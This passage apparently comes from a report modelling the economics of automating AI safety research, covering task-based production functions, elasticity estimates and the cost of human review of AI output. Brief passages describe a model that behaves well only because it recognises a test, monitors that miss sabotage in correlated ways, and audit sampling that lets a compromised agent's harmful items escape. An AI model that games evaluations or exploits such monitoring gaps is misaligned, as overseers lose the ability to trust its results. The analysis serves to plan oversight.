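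The value of human work changes even more abruptly. With unlimited AI labour and σ = 0.5, an extra human hour adds 100 units of output at 90 per cent automation and 10,000 at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent it adds one unit, the same as an AI hour. Korinek and Suh prove the equivalent result for wages, whose upper bound rises without limit as automation nears completion and then collapses. Wages fall earlier if the stock of machines is limited. In one example with ten units of machine labour per unit of human labour and σ = 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They start to fall at about 83 per cent automation, and fall by roughly 85 per cent well before automation is complete.

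One of a modeller's main decisions is therefore whether machines will ever automate every task. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, machines can automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year without ever automating them all. But the brain's computing capacity is finite, which suggests that there is a maximum, in which case full automation arrives at a definite date. Their scenarios place that date 5 or 20 years away, based on a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

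They add that a society may keep some tasks for people even when machines could do them, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. Similarly, if a company requires a person to approve each new model before release, β stays below 1 whatever AI systems can do, and the company's own rule imposes the ceiling. The company could remove the ceiling at any time by changing the rule, and the table suggests that it would be more tempted to do so as its supply of AI labour grew.

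Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy with an online version that anyone can run, assumes that AI can do every task given enough computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh allow for some tasks that resist automation. GATE links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. Beyond a starting point, each tenfold increase in effective computing power (hardware adjusted for better algorithms) automates the same fraction of all tasks, until none are left. If full automation takes five such increases, the last 20 per cent of tasks take one increase, the same as the first 20 per cent.

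Users of *GATE* can change how much computing power full automation requires. They can also make investors assign some probability to AI stalling at, say, 90 per cent automation, though Epoch keeps full automation as the true outcome in every run. Once the economy is fully automated, AI is a perfect substitute for all human labour, so investment can produce labour. *GATE* offers two extreme settings for human workers before that point. They either move freely to the remaining tasks or stay out of work once AI has taken theirs. The ceilings of 100H and 10H above correspond to these two settings.

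The March 2025 version of GATE leaves out both productivity growth from sources other than AI and the automation of research. In the model, spending on research improves chips and algorithms, and a richer economy can spend more, but AI systems never take over researchers' tasks. GATE is therefore a poor guide to safety research, part of which AI systems already do, though its task structure can be used to model oversight.

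### Weak links in the history of growth

The most detailed attempt to fit a task model to data is by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, distinguish three kinds of productivity:

- how good machines are at each task;
- how good people are at each task;
- a general factor that multiplies all output, such as better product quality.

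A firm gives a task to machines when they can do it more cheaply than people, which depends on how the two compare in price and productivity. In the safety project, AI would take over labelling as soon as an AI label cost less than a human one.

Jones and Tonetti prove that all the tasks together behave like a two-input function,

S = [(BM)^ρ + (AH)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

written here in this report's notation. It resembles a CES function, but its coefficients A and B change as automation proceeds. When machines take over more tasks, people concentrate on fewer, which raises A. The machines spread over more tasks, which lowers B. If everyone and every machine is equally good at all tasks and σ = 0.5, moving from 50 to 90 per cent automation raises A from 4 to 100 and lowers B from 4 to about 1.2. With unlimited AI labour, output is simply AH, so A is the ceiling from the earlier table under another name.

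The result also explains why an estimate of how easily machines replace people can mislead. When the price of machines falls, firms use more of them on tasks that are already automated and also automate new tasks. The measured elasticity between people and machines combines both responses, so it is higher than the elasticity between tasks. Using the measured elasticity in the formula for the ceiling would therefore overestimate the ceiling.

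Jones and Tonetti then use the model to explain past growth in the United States. In private business, total factor productivity (the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not account for) rose by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. The coefficient on labour rose by 2.3 per cent a year while the coefficient on capital fell by 1.0 per cent. The model predicts that the coefficient on capital will fall, even as machines improve, if machines keep spreading to more tasks.

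Automating a task does not raise productivity immediately, because firms switch when people and machines cost the same. The gain comes later because machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. For safety work, this suggests that switching to AI labelling might save little in the first year but a great deal by the fifth. It also suggests that the other nine tasks would soon limit the gains from improving labelling alone.

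The historical figures are uncertain. Nobody keeps records of which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate them, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also assume that firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Their January 2026 draft used σ = 0.5, where the March version uses 0.3, and the share of lost growth was 134 per cent. Halving the estimated rate of automation in that draft reduced the share to 45 per cent. These changes affect the size of the finding more than its direction.

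In the model's projections, automation speeds up the production of ideas, which improves machines and leads to more automation. Growth then accelerates slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until about 2060. In both cases the remaining human tasks hold growth back, and it explodes only when the last of them is automated.

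The January draft compares a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3 per cent of tasks and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The long-run outcomes are completely different, but output per person follows almost the same path in all three for 75 years. Decades of growth data would therefore not reveal whether the last tasks would eventually be automated. A developer tracking its own safety output might face the same problem on a shorter timescale.

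Critics mostly question how much the weak links constrain growth and how soon they will be automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to economists seeing bottlenecks as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the timing. In the fastest scenario it discusses, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30 per cent.

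How these results apply to safety work depends heavily on the speed of automation. According to slides that Jones and Tonetti presented in January, machines have historically taken over about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, a safety team that had automated half its tasks would need 80 years to reach 90 per cent. The slow growth in the simulations partly reflects this historical rate, which a safety team need not repeat. Safety research also involves very little physical work, so non-cognitive tasks would limit its gains much less than they limit those of the whole economy. In the January draft, unlimited productivity at all cognitive tasks raises national output by only 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, because cognitive work accounts for a third of costs and the rest of the economy stays as it was.

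### When one bad task spoils the whole

The models so far measure how much of each task gets done and ignore how well. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a production function for work in which a single mistake ruins the product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A simple version is

S = N × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀,

where N is the number of projects and each q is the probability that a task goes right. If each of the ten tasks goes right 99 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of projects are sound. If the figure is 95 per cent, only 60 per cent are.

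Unlike in the CES function, the automated tasks can still limit how much research is sound even when AI labour is unlimited. Suppose AI systems do nine tasks and get each right 90 per cent of the time. Then at most 39 per cent of projects are sound, no matter how many copies run or how well a person does the tenth task. The developer can start more projects, but it cannot tell which results are sound.

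O-ring production also affects whether automating a task is worthwhile. Suppose a project has ten tasks and is worth $10 million only if all of them are done correctly. People do each task with 99 per cent reliability, for $100,000 per task. Replacing them on one task with a free AI system that is 95 per cent reliable saves $100,000 in wages, but it lowers the project's chance of success from 90.4 to 86.8 per cent, an expected loss of about $365,000. A developer can therefore lose money by automating a task that AI does almost as well as people.

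But the result can reverse if people keep their jobs and spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, as workers do in Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's O-ring model of automation. If the extra time raised reliability on each of the other nine tasks from 99 to 99.5 per cent, 90.8 per cent of projects would be sound, slightly more than before the less reliable AI system was introduced. A developer therefore cannot decide whether to automate one task without considering how that would affect the others.

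Some safety work fits this description well because a mistake would invalidate the conclusion and be hard to notice. If the test software crashes, someone sees it and reruns the test, so more labour makes up for poor reliability and the CES function is adequate. But if the coding model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well because of that, the results look clean even though the conclusion is invalid. Arguments that a model is safe to release also fit the description when each step relies on the one before.

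Exploratory research and oversight with several independent layers do not fit a model in which one failed task undermines the rest. Nine failed research ideas do not make a tenth that works any less useful. If three monitors each miss a tenth of sabotage attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But monitors built from the same AI model may miss the same attempts, and then the extra layers add much less protection.

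Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can cause great harm. An attacker, or an AI system trying to evade its overseers, needs only one task in the chain to fail.

### Whether the list stays the same

The obvious objection to all these models is that they assume a fixed list of tasks, while real work gains new ones. When spreadsheets arrived, accountants did the old calculations faster and also took on analyses that nobody had attempted by hand. If safety work changes in the same way, a rise in β on today's list may be a poor guide to how much work people will have.

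Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks. They divide work into very small "atomistic" tasks, close to basic functions of the brain. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new occupation, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting text, reading the reply and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If AI systems can do each of these tasks, they can do the new job too.

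Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed by defining tasks broadly and letting the methods change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor guided by satellite. In the safety project, reading thousands of programs for signs of sabotage and examining the model's internal computations would be two procedures for the same task. Jones and Tonetti also have a technical reason to keep the list fixed. When tasks are complements, adding one tends to reduce output because the same people have one more weak link to attend to.

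This makes the objection more serious for safety work, where automation can easily create new tasks. Suppose AI systems take over nine of the ten tasks in the project, and the team adds two new ones for people, checking a sample of the AI labels and checking that the AI agents have not tampered with the test software. People now have three tasks instead of one, although β is still 90 per cent on the original list. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling falls from 100H to about 11H, and with σ close to 0 it falls from 10H to 3.3H.

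The team adds the two checks to make the result more reliable. That benefit appears only in something like the O-ring function, so in a model that counts only quantities, the checks look like pure waste. A task-based model of safety work therefore needs to include both the amount of work and its quality, or it will imply that the team should drop the checks.

Korinek and Suh's reply does not fully address this case. An AI system that can label programs can probably also do the new task of checking labels. But the team may want a person to check them because a person is not another copy of the system under suspicion. The task is then to get an independent opinion, which more capable AI does not automatically provide.

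People may also take on new tasks because AI makes them quick enough to be worth doing, and Cunningham suspects this is mostly what is happening with language models now. He compares it to a luxury car falling to the price of an ordinary one. Buyers gain, but by much less than the drop in the luxury car's price. He proposes asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, in addition to timing the tasks. For a safety team, that would mean recording how many human hours each finished project needs, including hours spent on checks that did not exist before. If that number fell from 1,000 to 300 while β on the old list rose to 90 per cent, the drop in hours would be a better guide than β to how many people the team still needs.

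## What estimated elasticities say about near-total replacement

Economists estimate σ from how buyers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. Tom Davidson of Forethought notes in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold. Forecasts of automated research apply these estimates to changes of several orders of magnitude.

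The table shows why this is risky. It gives output, relative to its starting level, as AI labour grows and human labour stays fixed, using the CES function with half the initial budget going to people.

| AI labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.3 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 32 | 111 | 266 |

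The highest output is only 9 per cent above the lowest after a doubling, but 133 times the lowest after a thousandfold increase.

Evidence on substitution between people and AI systems is scarce. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) comes closest, with data on what thousands of companies spent on online contract workers and on AI providers from 2021 to 2025. It finds that companies are replacing these workers with AI. But by design it covers the kind of work most exposed to AI, so its results may not carry over to designing or judging a safety test. The best-known estimate for AI developers is of substitution between researchers and computing power, not between researchers and AI systems.

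### Compute as an input to research

To find out whether a training method produces deceptive models, a safety team has to train and test models, which takes computing power, or compute. Cheap AI labour does not remove that need, and it competes with the experiments for compute because AI researchers run on the same chips.

Suppose a team has a fixed number of chips, all running experiments, and could raise its research labour a hundredfold by using half of them to run AI researchers. If experiments and labour are strong complements (σ = 0.5, with equal weights), research effort falls by 0.5 per cent, because the loss of experiments slightly outweighs the gain in labour. The team does best by moving about 6 per cent of its chips, which raises research effort by 75 per cent. At σ = 2, moving half the chips raises research effort 29-fold.

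In this example, AI researchers are perfect substitutes for human ones. The team could dismiss all its people and lose almost nothing, even in the case where experiments hold research back. A shortage of compute therefore limits how much research a developer can do but does not by itself protect jobs. It can still affect employment indirectly, because a developer short of chips may prefer human researchers, who don't need chips to think.

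Compute can also slow research without imposing a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at a leading AI company. If research follows a Cobb–Douglas function and the company chooses its inputs to minimise costs, the exponent on compute is also about two thirds. Increasing labour a thousandfold while holding compute for experiments fixed would then raise research effort only about tenfold.

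Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips between experiments and AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. It quotes a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell from that figure how much compute is left for experiments.

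### Whitfill and Wu's study

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, estimates σ between research compute and labour at four AI developers. It covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The companies publish little of the required data, so most of it is estimated.

| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu measured it | Main weakness |
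|---|---|---|
| Labour | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business data provider | Includes operations and product staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by company and year | Repeats the previous year's figure when a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |
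| Wages | Financial statements for DeepMind and, in its early years, OpenAI; job advertisements and salary websites for the rest | Many values are imputed |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips | Requires guesses about which chips each company used |

The method assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and labour for its research. If K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute, then

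ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r).

Whitfill and Wu fit this line to the data, and its slope is their estimate of σ. They give each company its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies rather than lasting differences between them.

They also try a second version, which replaces research compute with the number of experiments it can support on models near the frontier (the most advanced in existence). These experiments need more compute as AI models grow, so a fixed amount of compute supports fewer of them. The number of experiments is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's main models. In practice, this means adding training compute to the equation as a control.

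| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, grouped by company | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error, allowing for errors in the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Approximate 95 per cent range, using the larger error | 1.3 to 3.9 | −0.9 to 0.7 |
| Observations | 27 | 27 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the first version, while the second allows almost no substitution. Even the larger standard errors may be too small, because they are based on only four companies. The paper also reports 27 observations, but the periods listed for the companies add up to only 25 company-years.

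The second result holds up better when Whitfill and Wu vary the data and methods, with estimates from −0.77 to 0.13, all well below 1. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the 0.89 estimate as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would make compute and labour complements rather than substitutes.

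### How the same data give two answers

A simplified example shows how the versions diverge. Suppose that over several years:

- compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages;
- research compute per employee rises a hundredfold;
- the compute needed to train a frontier model rises a thousandfold.

In the first version, relative prices change tenfold and the mix of inputs changes a hundredfold. On a logarithmic scale, the change in the mix is twice as large as the change in prices, so σ is 2. In the second version, a near-frontier experiment needs a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per employee falls tenfold, a change half as large as the price change on a logarithmic scale, so σ is 0.5.

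Both calculations use the same company data, in which the share of spending that goes to compute rises. That rise looks like substitution if the relevant price is that of compute, which fell, and like complementarity if it is that of an experiment, which rose. Spending data alone can't show which price is relevant, because that depends on what research needs. The price of compute is the better measure if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the price of an experiment is better if a finding counts only once it holds on a model near the frontier. Safety research probably includes both kinds of work, since a team can study some failures in small models but has to test a new model's behaviour on that model.

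Whitfill and Wu say they would choose the second version if they had to, because adding training compute to the equation changes the estimate enormously, and it should not if the first version is right. They acknowledge that this argument is far from conclusive, since adding a control can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

The second estimate of σ is also doubtful because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company and year. They recognise that this holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Once the equation controls for training compute, prices can explain only changes in headcount, so the estimate describes how hiring moved with prices and uses no observed change in the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate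 that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than the one third that Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two sources may define the categories differently.

One critic calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method gives a cost of about $30 million for OpenAI's research compute, although the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024. They replied that such an underestimate biases the slope only if it varies with relative prices. They conceded that the first version omits improvements in algorithms, which let the same chips run more experiments. In the simplified example, a tenfold improvement in algorithms would lower the first estimate from 2 to 1.5, because both the price of useful compute and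 its quantity per employee would have changed by more than they did in the raw figures.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings "inconclusive". A more basic limitation for near-total replacement is that the estimates do not compare people with AI systems. In the data, all labour before 2025 counts as human, and the accompanying model then adds AI researchers to human ones as perfect substitutes. Neither version isolates safety research or covers oversight. The 2.58 figure is therefore not an estimate of the elasticity between a developer's human and AI safety researchers.

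### The dispute over large changes in inputs

Davidson's note responds to a sceptical argument that uses an elasticity estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7. If the same value applied to labour and compute in AI research, then with compute fixed, unlimited labour could make progress only about six times as fast. Estimates from elsewhere in the economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times.

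Forethought considers limits below 10 implausible. With abundant labour, a company could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones, and none of these has a clear counterpart in a factory. The usual estimates also describe adding more workers, whereas AI workers may also become better and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. He also notes that elasticities estimated over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. His own range for σ is about 0.83 to 1.

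He adds that values within this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That is generous, because with equal weights and fixed compute, a 1,000-fold increase in labour already speeds up progress 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up 20-fold and 316-fold, respectively.

In the discussion of the note, one critic argued that history counts against strong complementarity. The critic estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, whichever grew more slowly should have become a hard bottleneck, yet companies still found more of both useful. A calculation with σ = 0.7 supports this objection. If the inputs are in balance today and compute per researcher has risen ten-thousandfold, doubling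 the number of researchers at the start of the period would have sped up progress by only about 1.1 per cent, even though researchers made major advances in those years.

One reply was that relative prices had also changed by orders of magnitude. Unless the inputs are perfect complements, a large change in relative prices should produce a large change in the mix, so we cannot infer σ from quantities alone. This is correct, but it is not enough to defend the sceptical argument. If compute and labour were complements, cheaper chips should have reduced compute's share of spending. The critic observed that this share had risen, which is also why Whitfill and Wu's first version produces a σ above 1.

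Davidson offered a better defence of complementarity, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. He guessed that the number of such experiments a company can run had stayed level or fallen slightly over the decade, because training runs grew about as fast as the supply of chips, or faster. Effective research labour might have grown only tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. At σ = 0.7, experiments would then have become more of a constraint, but extra researchers would still have been useful. Companies would also have to keep spending more on compute to run the same number of experiments.

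This defence conflicts with a point in Davidson's own note, where he argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be a severe bottleneck because the number the world could run fell considerably over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. Another participant questioned whether the number had fallen within companies. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half its training budget on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run. Davidson thought training runs had grown faster than that, but said he was not confident.

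Davidson called the historical objection compelling against the simple version with raw compute, and said it strengthened his view that σ is above about 0.83 there. The critic in turn accepted that a different function might still produce a low limit on speed. In such a function, more compute would always help, but labour could multiply compute's effect only up to a point. Unlike the CES function, it would not treat the two inputs symmetrically.

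Davidson and the critic also discussed an imaginary company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times as slowly and whose best researchers are only as good as OpenAI's typical ones. The critic expected this company to progress perhaps ten times as slowly. He argued that faster and better staff should therefore bring a similar gain, since the returns are unlikely to stop exactly at the human level. Davidson replied that the slow staff might have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. But he agreed that extra chips would probably help even the slow staff, for instance by letting them automate a search through many designs, and he considered this the strongest argument against his near-frontier version.

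Better data could resolve some of this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying labour as well, using AI labour to keep the cost down. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would show which input is scarcer now, but would help little in predicting the effects of near-total replacement. With equal weights, doubling one input raises output by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 46 per cent at σ = 2, a difference few managers could detect.

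### When the easy substitutions run out

Even an accurate estimate of today's σ may not predict the effects of large changes. A dispute about remote work shows why. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, examines what would happen to the US economy if AI could do every job task that a person can do from home. Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, classify the tasks in a government database, and it labelled 34 per cent of them remote.

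Barnett then looked to the pandemic for evidence on how well remote work can replace in-person work. About a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, but output fell by only about 9 per cent, and he attributed much of that fall to people leaving the workforce. Fitting a CES function to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which he warned readers to treat with great caution. He also considered studies of skilled and unskilled labour, which suggest a value of up to about 4. In his scenarios, AI increases the supply of remote labour 100 to 1,000 times. The economy would double if σ were 0.5 and grow more than tenfold if it were 10, and he thought the second scenario more likely.

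A critic objected that the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest ones to do remotely, so their success is weak evidence about the tasks that did not move. The critic added that large government stimulus supported output at the time. The pessimistic value of 0.5 was also poorly supported, because it came from a rough guess about how consumers substitute between food and other goods, and studies of how industries use one another's products often find values much closer to zero.

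The theoretical objection would apply even with perfect data. The critic divided the economy into an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each combining remote and in-person work. Consumers can easily switch between the firms' products, but neither firm can easily replace one kind of work with the other. The economy-wide σ is a weighted average of these elasticities, and the weights shift as remote labour grows. In one version, σ starts at about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic scenario, but output levels off at 2.3 times its initial value. If σ had stayed at 10, a thousandfold increase in remote labour would have raised output about 300-fold.

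The same thing can happen within a safety team. Suppose its staff spend 90 hours a week writing test problems and labelling results, where σ between people and AI systems is 3, and 10 hours judging whether the tests are sound, where σ is 0.5. AI systems initially supply as many hours as people in each group of tasks, at the same price. The price of AI labour then falls while wages stay the same, and the team keeps each group's output constant at the lowest cost. The last column shows what a single CES function would predict with σ = 2.75, the value one would measure for the whole team at the start.

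| Price of AI labour | Human hours, writing and labelling | Human hours, judging | Total human hours | Prediction with σ fixed at 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 9% lower | 77.5 | 9.8 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Half | 22.8 | 8.5 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| One hundredth | almost none | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.001 |

The single function predicts weekly human hours to within a tenth of an hour when AI labour becomes 9 per cent cheaper, and it is still close when the price has halved. At a hundredth of the original price, it predicts less than four seconds of human work a week, but the team needs five and a half hours. The hours spent judging cannot fall below five, half the original number, because σ for that work is 0.5.

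The last few hours are a different kind of work, so we can infer almost nothing about them from the first 90 per cent of the reduction. If AI systems learn to judge tests well, σ in the second group will rise, and an estimate from today's judging tasks will instead overstate how many people the team needs.

### Functions that let the elasticity vary

Economists have several alternatives to a single constant σ. A nested CES function puts one CES function inside another. For safety research, human labour H and AI labour M might first combine into total labour L, which then combines with experimental compute E:

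L = [aH^ρ + (1 − a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R = [bE^θ + (1 − b)L^θ]^(1/θ).

Here R is research effort, b is the weight on compute, ρ sets how easily AI systems replace people, and θ sets how easily labour replaces experiments. The formula separates ρ from θ, which readers of Whitfill and Wu's paper could easily confuse. Their model of automated research is the special case in which people and AI systems are perfect substitutes, and their data concern only θ.

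A nested function can also represent groups of tasks, as in the safety team example. Both uses require prices and quantities for every input in every nest, and modellers often have to guess. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, places AI and formal workers in an inner nest and combines them with physical capital in an outer one. It calls the inner elasticity its pivotal parameter. Because no direct estimates exist for Latin America, it uses indirect evidence to explore values from 0.8 to 1.6, a range that includes both complements and substitutes.

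A variable-elasticity function lets σ change with the mix of inputs. For instance, σ might be 2 when people and AI systems work equal hours and fall by 0.25 each time AI hours per human hour double, reaching 1 at 16 AI hours per human hour. To detect such a decline, an economist would need data from teams with very different mixes. Data from a team that has never used more than two AI hours per human hour would show σ falling only to 1.75. Even with this function, the economist has to assume how σ behaves outside the observed range.

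Explicit task models derive σ from the costs of doing each task. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for computer vision. It separates the fixed cost of training an AI system for a task from the cost of each use, and estimates both with the help of an experiment in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task. Because of the fixed cost, whether AI is cheaper than a person depends on how often the task is done. Suppose an AI monitor costs $200,000 to train and one cent per check, while a person costs $10 per check. The monitor is cheaper only above about 20,000 checks, so a small developer and a large one would respond differently to the same fall in price.

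| Function | What can change | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single CES | Nothing, σ is constant | Prices and quantities of two inputs |
| Nested CES | Overall σ, as spending shifts between nests | Prices and quantities for every nest, and an elasticity for each |
| Variable elasticity | σ, along a path chosen in advance | Observations across a wide range of mixes |
| Explicit tasks | σ, as AI systems take over tasks | A list of tasks, the cost and quality of human and AI work on each, and how the tasks combine |

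A task model needs the most data, but a developer could collect much of it without waiting for people to become scarce. It can time its staff on each task and test AI systems on the same tasks, including those it has no plans to automate. It is much harder to measure how the tasks combine. Tadepalli, for instance, assumes that the tasks of AI research are complements, and leaves the competing uses of compute to future work. A safety team could learn something about how tasks combine by cutting back one task, such as the final human judgement, in a few projects and having independent reviewers look for errors.

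### A test for published elasticities

Anyone who wants to apply a published σ to near-total replacement can ask five questions:

1. Which inputs does it compare? The relevant pair is human and AI labour doing the same safety work. Whitfill and Wu compare compute with labour, and Barnett compares remote with in-person tasks.
2. How far did the mix move in the data? Cutting human labour to 1 per cent while AI labour grows tenfold changes the ratio a thousandfold, or by about ten doublings. A study in which the ratio only doubled covers the first of them.
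3. Which work did buyers automate first? If they started with the easiest tasks, σ is probably lower for the tasks that remain.
4. Does σ stay on the same side of 1 when the researchers measure an input or its price differently? Whitfill and Wu's first estimate does not.
5. How long did buyers have to adjust? A response measured over one year may understate what a company can do once it has reorganised its work.

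An estimate that compares the right inputs but fails the second or third question can still help developers plan next year's hiring, but they should not use it to decide how many people they can eventually do without.

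## Human review of AI work as a cost

For oversight, a developer can work out how many people it needs without estimating an elasticity. It multiplies the number of AI outputs, Q, by the review time for each, v, as before, and then by the audit fraction, f, because people need not check everything:

human hours = Q × f × v.

Suppose AI systems produce 100,000 items a day and each takes six minutes to review. Reviewing all of them takes 10,000 hours, or 1,250 people working eight-hour days. Auditing 2 per cent of them takes 25 people.

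If volume grows eightfold in a year, the developer can hire 175 more reviewers, cut the audit fraction from 2 to 0.25 per cent, cut the average review from six minutes to 45 seconds, or hold back most of the new output.

Auditing a smaller fraction of AI work can still show how reliable the systems are in general, but it is a poor way to stop particular harmful acts. Twenty-five people review 2,000 items a day both before and after the growth in volume. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, they find about two faulty items a day in both cases, so they can estimate the fault rate equally well. But the number they miss rises from 98 a day to 798. Isolated problems also become easier to miss. If one compromised agent produces 100 harmful items a day, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them falls from 87 to 22 per cent.

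### What happened when output grew

The best evidence on how a company adjusts comes from ordinary software engineering. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study estimates the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, which removes company-wide trends.

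Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company approached its target in the tenth month, and the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. In terms of the formula, the company handled the growth in Q partly by moving review to machines and probably also by letting v fall.

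The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after merging. That is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but neither measure would include a hidden vulnerability, or code that an AI system had sabotaged, until someone found it. The evidence also comes from a single company, where conditions were unusually favourable for AI because the company paid for the tools without limits on use.

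*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations' open-source AI projects. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without such traces, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But only about half of their pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before they had agents, so automation explains at most part of the difference.

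### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model the same pressure for a whole economy. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task i two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t(i)/X.

K is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on, w is the wage, X is the stock of human experience, and t(i) is the time until the task's outcome is clear. This last term differs from v, the minutes a person spends on a review. A reviewer might read an investment plan in an hour but remain responsible for it until it succeeds or fails years later, and the model counts that whole period as a cost.

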